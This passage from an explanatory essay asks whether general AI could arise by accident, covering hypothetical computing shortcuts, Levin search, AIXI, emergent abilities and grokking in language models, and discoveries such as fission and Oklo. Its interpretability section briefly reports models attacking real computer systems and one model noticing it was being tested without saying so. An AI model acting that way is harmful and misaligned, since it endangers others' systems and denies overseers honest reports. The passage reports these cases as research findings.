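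*Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves* (Bacon, 2003) found that loops carrying only one bit each would be enough, if people could make many of them. Each loop turns a probability p into 2p(1 − p), which nearly doubles it when p is small. Using loops repeatedly would therefore distinguish an impossible event from one with a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Unlike Abrams and Lloyd's operation, Bacon's method can use standard techniques for correcting quantum errors.

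Other schemes fail for reasons their inventors overlooked. One is to leave a computer running on Earth while you fly around at nearly the speed of light, so that centuries pass for the computer and only years for you. But to gain an exponential amount of computing time, you would need an exponential amount of fuel. Another is a machine that does its first step in one second, its second in half a second, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two seconds. After fewer than 150 steps, each step would have to take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and most physicists think durations that short have no meaning.

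Aaronson suggests that we might eventually treat the hardness of NP-complete problems as a principle of physics, like the rule against perpetual motion. This would count against any new law that made them easy. The evidence is that attempts to find counterexamples have failed. People came to trust the rule against perpetual motion in the same way, but over a much longer time. However, most specific proposals for how quantum theory might be wrong would give computers more power, so if physicists did find a flaw in the theory, a jump in computing power would be a realistic possibility.

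### P versus NP in late 2026

If P equals NP, an ordinary computer could in theory solve all these problems quickly, without new physics. As of early December 2026, nobody has proved whether it does, but AI models have changed much of the research around the question.

In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger version of the belief that P and NP differ. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of simple conditions. It states that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed positive c. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new running time as about 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n), ignoring constants, which grows slightly more slowly than any such 2ᶜⁿ. The method gives no new results for other well-known NP-complete problems, such as finding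 the shortest tour of a list of cities. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the method will beat existing software in practice.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP are different, which suggests the opposite. VP and VNP are counterparts of P and NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the proof the field's most important result of the year, but explains that such calculations may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so the proof does not settle whether P and NP are different.

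Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the November result had raised it to 96%. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt a proof was "not far". Fortnow is just as sure that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

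Many clever people have failed to find a fast method, but this is weaker evidence that none exists than it used to be. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints notes from two years earlier, which gave the same reason for believing two other conjectures about the speed of algorithms. AI models have since helped to refute both. The notes gave an additional reason to believe that P and NP differ, which is that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve all the others too. Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof that P equals NP might be useless in practice, because the method could be too slow to run.

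### Trying every program

Vast computing power would matter for intelligence because it can replace insight. If some possible program is generally intelligent, a sufficiently powerful computer could find it by searching, without anyone knowing how it works.

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin (not the biologist Michael Levin) described a systematic way to do this. His method, now called Levin search, runs all possible programs side by side and gives an n-bit program about 1/2ⁿ of the running time. Whenever a program produces an answer, the computer checks it. If finding and checking a correct answer with some n-bit program takes t steps, Levin search needs about 2ⁿ × t steps. It is therefore slower than the best program by at most a fixed factor, even if nobody has thought of that program.

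The fixed factor is the problem, because it doubles with every added bit. Suppose a computer performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, about as many as the fastest supercomputers, and spends a million steps on each program:

| Program length | Number of programs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 second |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 2 seconds |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13 days |
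| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 billion years |

A computer needs roughly a hundred bits to store the word "intelligence". Nobody knows how short a program for general intelligence could be, but if it took 1,000 letters, or 8,000 bits, there would be about 10²⁴⁰⁸ programs of that length. A million steps would also be far too few to tell whether a program could learn anything interesting.

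Faster conventional computers would hardly help, because each extra bit doubles the search time. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more bits in the same time. An uncharacterised effect that made chips cheaper or faster would have the same limitation. The search becomes practical only if the search time stops doubling, which a time loop or a reliable nonlinear operation would achieve.

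With that kind of power, you could find the shortest program that reproduces a given dataset within a given number of steps. This is an NP problem, since you can check a proposed program by running it. A short program that reproduces a lot of data has to exploit regularities in the data. For example, a program could store the time of every sunrise for a century as a long list, but it would be much shorter if it calculated the times from the motion of the Earth. It could also predict sunrises that were not in the data.

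Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a mathematical description of an ideal agent, called AIXI, in 2000. AIXI considers every program q that could be generating its surroundings and that agrees with everything it has observed so far. It then compares plans for how to act:

value of a plan = sum over q of 2^(−length of q) × reward the plan would earn if q were true

The agent chooses the plan with the highest value. A program three bits shorter than another counts eight times as much, so simple explanations get the most weight. Given enough experience, such an agent should learn to do well in a very wide range of environments without being taught language, physics or chess separately.

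No computer can run AIXI exactly because, as Turing proved, there is no general way to tell which programs will finish. Hutter therefore also described a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length l and running time t. It needs about t × 2ˡ steps for each decision, so the number of steps again doubles with each extra bit of program length. In 2011 Veness and colleagues published a rough approximation that considers a much narrower range of explanations. It learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

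### What people would still have to supply

Even unlimited computing power would not produce AGI by itself. Suppose a laboratory accidentally grows a crystal that behaves like a time loop. Whatever passes through it has to come out unchanged, but unless somebody encodes a question, the result will be something like a steady voltage. The loop can find a solution among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates only if a programmer has written a rule that recognises solutions and skips everything else.

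People also have to write AIXI's program for comparing plans, decide what counts as a reward, and connect the agent to sensors and to something it can control. They must choose the programming language that determines which explanations count as short. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that a poor choice of language can make AIXI behave badly for a very long time.

An accident is easier to imagine if people use such a computer for a narrower purpose. An investment firm might ask it for the shortest program that reproduces all the firm's market data and news reports. To compress the news well, the program might have to model what people know and want, so it could have much broader abilities than the firm intended. Language models acquired some of their abilities in a similar way, by predicting text.

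But, as Layzell's radio circuits showed, a search returns whatever scores best, which might not be intelligent. If the firm supplied only share prices, the shortest program might combine a few simple trends with a list of corrections. An undiscovered law could remove almost all the work of searching, but how general the result was would still depend on the data and objective people chose.

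## Has AI already gained abilities that nobody planned?

Language models are the best real example of a simple objective leading to broad abilities. Developers train them to predict text, and through this training the models have learned to translate, do arithmetic and write programs. Engineers understand the chips these models run on, so the models are evidence about unexplained computation, not unknown physics.

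### How predicting text can teach arithmetic

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error on that token, the loss, is:

loss = −ln(probability it gave to the token that came next)

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss is then 1.61. A probability of 0.5 would have reduced it to 0.69, and certainty would have reduced it to zero. Training moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

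new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit increase in the weight)

Developers choose the text, the layout of the network and the formula for the loss, but not what the weights end up doing. For example, many web pages contain bills, and a network that can add will predict the total at the bottom better than one that can't. If small changes to the weights lead towards the ability to add, training will tend to make them, even if nobody planned for the network to learn arithmetic.

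Text prediction rewards knowledge of almost anything people write about, so it can produce far broader abilities than Thompson's objective, which rewarded a circuit only for telling two tones apart. These abilities can also combine. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, gave an example in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). A model that has learned to solve maths problems in English and is then trained on some French literature can solve maths problems in French.

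### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an early case from OpenAI. The researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews for about a month. Its only task was to predict the next byte, usually a single character. They gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

When the researchers examined the network's 4,096 units, they found one whose value tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They used this unit alone to classify film reviews and got 92.3% of them right, slightly better than a strong earlier system that had learned from labelled reviews. Using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.9%. Fixing the unit at a positive value also made the network write lines such as "Best hammock ever!", while a negative value made it write complaints.

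Keeping track of the mood helps with prediction, because an annoyed customer is more likely to write "disappointed" than "delighted". But the result was only partly unplanned. Radford and colleagues were looking for a network that represented sentiment, and they chose product reviews for that reason. They had not planned for a single unit to represent sentiment almost by itself. The network's abilities were also limited by its data. It did poorly at judging how similar two descriptions of images were, since product reviews contain few sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish".

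### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could learn a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it on puzzles that were unlikely to appear in its training text. In one, they inserted random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles with no examples, 45% with one, and 67% with a hundred. It could almost never reverse the letters of a word, however many examples it saw.

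GPT-3 could also do some arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a tenth of five-digit ones. A model with 13 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, got only about half of the two-digit additions right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found 17, so GPT-3 could not have memorised most of the answers. Some of its mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, suggested that it was working the sums out.

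This kind of learning matters for AGI because many definitions require a system to acquire new skills. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one from its training. Either way, nobody had programmed the ability or trained the model on a separate set of examples for each task.

By 2020, however, the ability was not a complete surprise. GPT-2, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, had already shown a weak form of it. Brown and colleagues predicted that it would improve with scale and trained GPT-3 partly to test this. Even so, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion of GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable how much had come from simply using a bigger model and more text.

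### Grokking, and a forgotten experiment

Researchers discovered another unexpected effect because somebody forgot to stop a program. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. On a clock numbered 0 to 96, 90 + 10 = 3, and 1 ÷ 2 = 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. Each network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 50 comes after 49.

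In the most striking run, the researchers trained a network on half of the 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the rest. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on the others, so it had only memorised answers. Researchers would normally stop at that point. Over the next 100,000 steps, it barely improved on the unseen divisions. By about a million steps, it got nearly all of those right too.

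Alethea Power, who led the team, said at a 2022 conference that the colleague training the network had gone on holiday and left it running, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). In MIT Technology Review's account, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally let some experiments run for days instead of hours. An automatic test then alerted the rest of the team to the network's new accuracy.

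The length of the training was accidental, but the team wanted the network to learn arithmetic and had supplied the data, the objective and the test that showed it had succeeded. Without the test, somebody could have come back from holiday and switched the program off without knowing that the network had learned arithmetic.

Researchers later worked out how some of these networks do their sums. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that had learned addition and found that it places the numbers around a circle. In simplified form, it turns a number a into the angle A = 360° × a/97, does the same for b, and combines the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

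cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A full turn brings you back to the start, so the wrapping happens automatically. A team at MIT found that other networks use a different method, based on the line halfway between the two angles. Versions of these two methods accounted for about 40% of the solutions the team examined, and Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that the team could not decipher the rest.

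Nanda also found that the general method developed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised answers. Test scores jumped only when the general method took over. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking in networks trained on images and language, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, even found it in linear regression, a standard method for fitting a line to data. These results make it unlikely that grokking depends on anything unusual in the hardware.

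### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Large models seem to gain some abilities all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On a test covering 57 subjects, including law and history, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

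Experts could misjudge what was limiting a model. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later passed the test mainly because of its greater scale, without a major change of design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p. If the digits are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability pᴸ. For five digits, this gives:

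| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

For a five-digit answer, raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% removes one wrong digit on average, and so does raising it from 70% to 90%. But the first step adds 14 percentage points to the share of fully correct answers, while the second adds 42. A steady improvement therefore looks sudden if researchers give no credit for partly correct answers.

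The three researchers acknowledged that real errors are not independent, but models in the GPT-3 family behaved much as the formula predicts. Their scores rose smoothly when the researchers counted wrong digits. When the researchers used more test questions, they found that even the small models got some answers completely right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

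Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of the tasks, the loss was improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They did not think this explained everything, because it did not help them predict when the scores would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later tested two smoother measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. On two broad exams, performance still improved only after the training loss fell below a threshold.

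Researchers also disagree about which measure matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a measure should reflect whether a model has mastered the task, as well as having a convenient mathematical form. If a model is calculating a dose of medicine, getting four digits out of five right is not much use. I therefore treat the smooth curves as good evidence about how abilities develop, and the all-or-nothing scores as better evidence about when they become useful.

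Predicting abilities in advance remains difficult. Developers can predict the average loss fairly well from the number of weights N and the amount of training text D, using a formula of this kind:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do is harder, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it a remaining challenge. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple trends in controlled experiments, but real models frequently depart from them. One reason is that training after the main run can bring out very different abilities in models that used similar amounts of computing. Whether emergent abilities appear suddenly is still contested, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

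This dispute is about whether abilities appear suddenly, but even an ability that develops gradually can be unplanned. Researchers can plot a smooth curve only for an ability they have thought to test, such as addition.

### How much can researchers explain?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its behaviour. Unlike Thompson when he studied his circuit, they can read each number in the network exactly, repeat a calculation as often as they like, and change one weight to see what happens.

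Even so, researchers have not fully explained a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team writes on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. For years the team's main aim was to understand their mechanisms fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year it has turned more towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Another is that models have done harmful things, such as attacking real computer systems, and the team has to find out why. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

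Partial explanations of how AI models work are improving. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse. The method helped Anthropic find cases where its model Claude Opus 4.6 registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its answers. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

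Some researchers are much more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. One neuron, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames this mostly on fixable flaws in older designs and on weak tools, but presents the idea as a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that short descriptions could predict when neurons would respond.

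The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods work on those companies' unpublished designs. Knowing what each neuron does would not immediately reveal everything a model can do, just as knowing every word in a language does not tell you which books people will write in it.

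An intelligent chemical mixture would probably be even harder to explain than a digital network, because researchers could not read its state exactly or restore it after each test. People could therefore create such a system without understanding it. However, being hard to explain does not make a system more likely to become intelligent.

### Unplanned abilities in a planned project

Barak told MIT Technology Review that many AI researchers compare their field to physics in the early 1900s, because experiments keep producing results that theory cannot explain. But the missing theory is about learning, and nothing suggests that it involves a new force. A model behaves almost the same when its weights are copied to a different make of chip, whereas Thompson's circuit worked less well even when it was moved to another part of the same chip.

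The projects were also deliberate. Brown and colleagues wanted language systems with some of the fluidity and generality of people, and they trained models of eight sizes to measure how performance changed. They later found that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, but they could not afford to train GPT-3 again. One participant in the 2021 discussion compared work on this scale to large particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills.

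The amount of computing required suggests how hard this would be to do by mistake. Wei and colleagues put GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10²³ operations. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the best an AI chip from 2022 could do, would need about ten years. Better methods have since reduced the computing needed for a given ability, but one machine accidentally left running over a holiday is still far more likely to produce a network that can divide than one that can discuss law and history.

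In these cases, the unplanned abilities appeared in projects that set out to build AI, so none is an example of a general system arising in a project that had nothing to do with intelligence.

This distinction may matter less for safety, because an ability to break into computers is equally dangerous whether it appears in a language model or in an experimental battery. Lauro Langosco, a researcher at Cambridge, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that nobody would know what GPT-5 could do until OpenAI had trained and tested it, and that this would become a much bigger problem as models became more powerful. In a passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that people routinely discover new abilities, including harmful ones, in large models, even years after training.

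The distinction affects the chance of catching a problem early. AI companies employ people to look for dangerous abilities, and can keep a model from the public while they look. A battery laboratory tests for charge and heat, and would have no reason to check whether its new material could plan.

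## What do accidental discoveries in other fields show?

Scientists have often found things they were not looking for, including X-rays, penicillin and nuclear fission. Whether these discoveries suggest that AGI could also arrive by accident depends on what the accident supplied in each case and what people had to add.

### Kinds of lucky discovery

Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, collected more than a hundred examples, many from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton. Yaqub sorted them by whether the researchers were trying to solve a particular problem, and by which problem the discovery solved:

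| Was there a particular problem? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | That problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Yes | A different problem | Pfizer was testing Viagra as a heart drug |
| No | An existing problem | X-rays |
| No | A problem that arose later | A chemist dropped a flask that cracked without flying apart, and later used the idea for safety glass in cars |

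A chemist who created AGI while looking for a better battery material would belong in the second row. The network that learned division while the researcher training it was on holiday belongs in the same row as Goodyear's rubber, because the team wanted it to learn arithmetic.

Somebody also has to recognise the discovery, and whether they do may depend on theory, their habits and instruments, a lucky mistake or other people. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays when he noticed a mysterious glow while repeating another physicist's experiments. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall spent months trying to grow bacteria from patients with inflamed stomachs. His laboratory threw away any dish that showed no growth after 48 hours. Over one Easter weekend the dishes stayed in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria grew. Earlier dishes had probably contained living bacteria too, but the laboratory threw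 them away before the growth was visible.

The accident may also supply only a small part of the final result. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin because a mould had contaminated one of his dishes. Other scientists and several drug companies turned it into a medicine more than ten years later. The mould they used was 3,000 times more potent than Fleming's. A laboratory aide, Mary Hunt, had found it on a rotten melon.

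### Nuclear fission

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium, which has 92 protons and was the heaviest element then known. They expected a uranium nucleus to absorb a neutron and then turn one of its neutrons into a proton, which would make element 93. This does happen. But some nuclei of a rarer form, uranium-235, did something else, for example:

²³⁵U + n → ¹⁴¹Ba + ⁹²Kr + 3n + about 200 MeV

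Here n is a neutron, and the uranium nucleus has split into barium and krypton. The energy released is nearly 50 times that of an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons), which uranium normally gives off. Fermi's group had produced nuclear fission, but nobody realised it for more than four years.

Fermi identified the products by their chemistry. One had a half-life of 13 minutes, and he showed that it was none of the elements from 86 to 92. He concluded that it must be heavier than uranium (Pearson, 2015, *On the belated discovery of fission*). He did not consider far lighter elements because physicists believed that a neutron could not knock anything larger than an alpha particle out of a nucleus.

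Theory supported this belief. According to Pearson, the accepted theory of alpha decay implied that uranium was only 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split in half as to emit an alpha particle. That figure assumes that the neutron knocks a ready-made piece out of the nucleus and the piece must then get through an electrical barrier. Fission doesn't work like that, so the figure couldn't be used to estimate how often it happened.

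Bad luck also helped keep Fermi's group from discovering fission. Segrè, a member of the group, recalled in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that they once covered their uranium with thin aluminium foil to block its ordinary alpha particles. The foil also stopped the fission fragments, which would have produced enormous pulses in the detector. Segrè had heard that a Swiss group saw such pulses but blamed a faulty detector. He was not sure that his own group would have understood them either.

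One chemist, Ida Noddack, suggested in 1934 that the uranium might be breaking into several large pieces. Fermi had separated his supposed element 93 from the other products by making it settle out of solution with manganese dioxide. According to the German Chemical Society (GDCh), Noddack showed that many medium-weight elements settle out in the same way, so the test proved little. The leading groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris knew of her article, but none followed it up. Noddack did not look for the fragments herself either, although Segrè thought doing so would have been easy.

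In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin tested a product they had taken for radium, element 88, and found it was barium, element 56. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled the Nazis to Sweden. Over Christmas, she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out an explanation in which a heavy nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds it together, while the electrical repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. They estimated that the two would cancel at about 100 protons. Uranium is close to that limit, so absorbing a neutron can make it wobble until it splits. By the middle of January, Frisch had measured the large pulses that the foil had prevented in Rome.

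Meitner and Frisch explained fission without proposing a new force, so it was an uncharacterised effect. Fermi's group in Rome had produced it repeatedly and measured the results carefully, but still missed it. An unintended intelligence would be even easier to miss in a laboratory that was not testing for one. However, the fission in Rome involved very few nuclei and was harmless. It became powerful only after people understood it and built reactors and bombs to multiply it. People would not deliberately amplify an intelligence they had not recognised.

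### Castle Bravo

Sometimes people know what they are making but misjudge how powerful it will be. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the bomb's designers predicted 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) Radioactive fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

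The usual explanation is that the designers misunderstood their fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium, which is a heavy form of hydrogen. During the explosion, neutrons turn lithium into tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. Both natural forms of lithium can do this:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + about 5 MeV

⁷Li + fast n → ⁴He + ³H + slower n

The lithium-6 reaction works with neutrons of any speed. The lithium-7 reaction needs a fast neutron, but it releases a slower one that can make more tritium from lithium-6. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. In the usual account, the designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert, but it roughly doubled the yield.

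In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024), Los Alamos scientists Bates and Chadwick say that this explanation is false. They agree that physicists knew little about the lithium-7 reaction before the test. A paper published on the day of the explosion put the reaction's likelihood at 50 millibarns, the unit physicists use for such reactions, but this covered only one of the ways it can happen. By July, Los Alamos had raised the estimate to 325, close to the modern value of 302. But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern software, lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, got similar results with separate software. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations had some other flaw, perhaps in their treatment of materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never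 be fully understood.

In February the designers had told the scientists in charge of the test that a yield this large was possible, though they did not expect it.

Castle Bravo therefore gives little support to the idea that people could create something powerful without trying, because its designers meant to build an enormous bomb and only its size surprised them. It more closely resembles a case in which a company trains an AI system for a limited purpose and finds that it can do much more. It also shows that experts can be right about one danger and wrong about another. Physicists correctly calculated in the 1940s that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but their successors underestimated Bravo's yield by a factor of about two.

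### The natural reactors at Oklo

In 1972 staff at a French enrichment plant noticed that a batch of uranium contained slightly too little uranium-235. They traced it to the Oklo mine in Gabon. *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (Davis, Gould and Sharapov, 2014) reports that uranium in some of the ore there was 0.600% uranium-235 instead of the normal 0.7202%. The missing uranium-235 had undergone fission about two billion years earlier, in nuclear reactors that formed naturally underground.

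A chain reaction keeps going only if k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, is at least 1. According to *Neutron Moderation in the Oklo Natural Reactor*, k can reach only 0.838 in a uniform mixture of today's natural uranium and ordinary water. A thousand fissions would cause 838 more, then 702, and the reaction would soon die out.

Uranium-235 was more plentiful when the reactors ran, because it decays faster than uranium-238, which makes up almost all the rest. Its half-life is 710 million years, compared with 4.51 billion. Two billion years ago, there was therefore 2^(2/0.71), or about 7.05, times as much uranium-235 as there is now, but only 2^(2/4.51), or about 1.36, times as much uranium-238. This gives:

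share of uranium-235 = (0.72 × 7.05) / (0.72 × 7.05 + 99.27 × 1.36) ≈ 3.6%

*Fundamental constants* (2024) puts the share at 3.68%, and most commercial reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%.

The ore also had to contain water, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium-235. It had to contain very little boron or other material that absorbs neutrons. The deposit had to be large enough that most neutrons did not escape.

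Water also kept the reactors from running out of control. As the rock heated up, the water boiled away, the neutrons stayed fast and the reaction stopped. It started again when the rock had cooled and water seeped back in. *Record of Cycling Operation of the Natural Nuclear Reactor* (Meshik, Hohenberg and Pravdivtseva, 2004) uses xenon gas trapped in the minerals to work out that one reactor ran for 30 minutes at a time, with gaps of two and a half hours. The paper puts the average power at Oklo at about 100 kilowatts over 150,000 years, while estimates of how long individual zones operated range from 100,000 to 850,000 years.

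A self-regulating nuclear reactor had formed naturally, although bacteria contributed by adding oxygen to the air. The oxygen allowed uranium to dissolve in water and later collect in rich deposits.

The reactors could also run under a fairly wide range of conditions. Davis and colleagues describe simulations of two of the reactor zones. One contained 2.5 grams of uranium oxide per cubic centimetre and the other only 0.85, but k was 1.033 in the first and 1.036 in the second. The poorer zone worked because its ore contained less material that absorbs neutrons. If general intelligence also depended on a few quantities falling within broad ranges, an accidental AGI would be much more plausible.

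### Superconductors without a theory

People can also use an effect for decades without agreeing on why it happens. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. For mercury, the first one discovered, the limit was 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. According to *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists* (2026), raising the limit to 22 degrees took 62 years. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported signs of superconductivity at higher temperatures in a ceramic made of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen. By 1993 researchers had reached 135 degrees above absolute zero with related materials called cuprates.

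Bednorz and Müller were looking for superconductors, so their discovery of superconductivity in cuprates was hardly an accident. The surprise was how well such an unlikely material worked. Physicists agree that the electrons form pairs, but they still do not fully understand why, according to *Chemical Perspectives on Cuprate Superconductivity* (2026). *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors* (Bathinda, 2026) describes three main schools of thought. One idea that has gained support is that repulsion between the electrons causes them to pair.

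Researchers improved the materials without a theory, by trying different recipes and measuring the results. They found that the effect occurs only in a narrow range of compositions, typically with about one electron missing for every five copper atoms. The furnace's temperature and the gas inside it also made a large difference. So a lack of theory would not by itself prevent somebody from making an intelligent device, or improving one by trial and error, nor would it mean that the device relied on a new law.

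Trial and error worked because superconductivity is easy to measure. The resistance falls to zero, and the material pushes out magnetic fields. Even so, a South Korean team mistakenly announced in July 2023 that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, and videos appeared to show pieces of it partly floating above magnets. Within weeks, other laboratories had traced the drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, and the floating to ordinary magnetism. General intelligence has no such quick test, so researchers could take much longer to correct a false claim or to notice a real case.

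### Single effects and adjusted parts

The most serious problem with all these comparisons is that fission, superconductivity and X-rays are single effects that appear whenever a few conditions hold. General intelligence, as far as anyone knows, needs many parts adjusted to one another and to the world. A brain with the usual number of nerve cells but random connections would probably do nothing useful.

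The chance of an effect appearing by accident falls quickly as the number of conditions it needs rises. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each condition has a 1 in 10 chance of holding by luck, and that the conditions are independent. An effect that needs four of them will appear in 1 place out of 10,000, so a million uranium deposits would contain about a hundred natural reactors. If an effect needs a hundred conditions, the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and no realistic number of attempts would make it likely. Even many accidental discoveries of effects that need only a few conditions are therefore weak evidence that an effect needing many could be found by accident.

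But this calculation assumes that all hundred parts must fall into place at once. Living things, neural networks and Thompson's evolved circuit also have many parts adjusted to one another, but in each case a single selection process adjusted them all, so the parts did not have to be set one by one, by luck or by hand. The rule for training a neural network is as short for a trillion weights as for ten. An accident would therefore only have to start a process that could build an intelligence, which might require almost as few conditions as a natural reactor. The estimate of 10⁻⁴⁵³ for fission was badly wrong because it assumed the wrong mechanism.

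This is a good reply, so the number of parts does not rule out an accident. But selection produces whatever its objective rewards, which is usually something narrow, such as telling two tones apart. It does not produce intelligence in the way that enough uranium and water produce a chain reaction.

Drug discovery has the same limitation. Paul Ehrlich found Salvarsan, the first effective treatment for syphilis, by testing one compound after another until he reached the 606th preparation. He knew very little about how it worked. His search was a form of selection, and he succeeded because he was testing the compounds for use as a drug.

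The process also has to suit the particular substrate. For example, nerve cells in a dish learned to find food on a grid under very few of the settings researchers tried.

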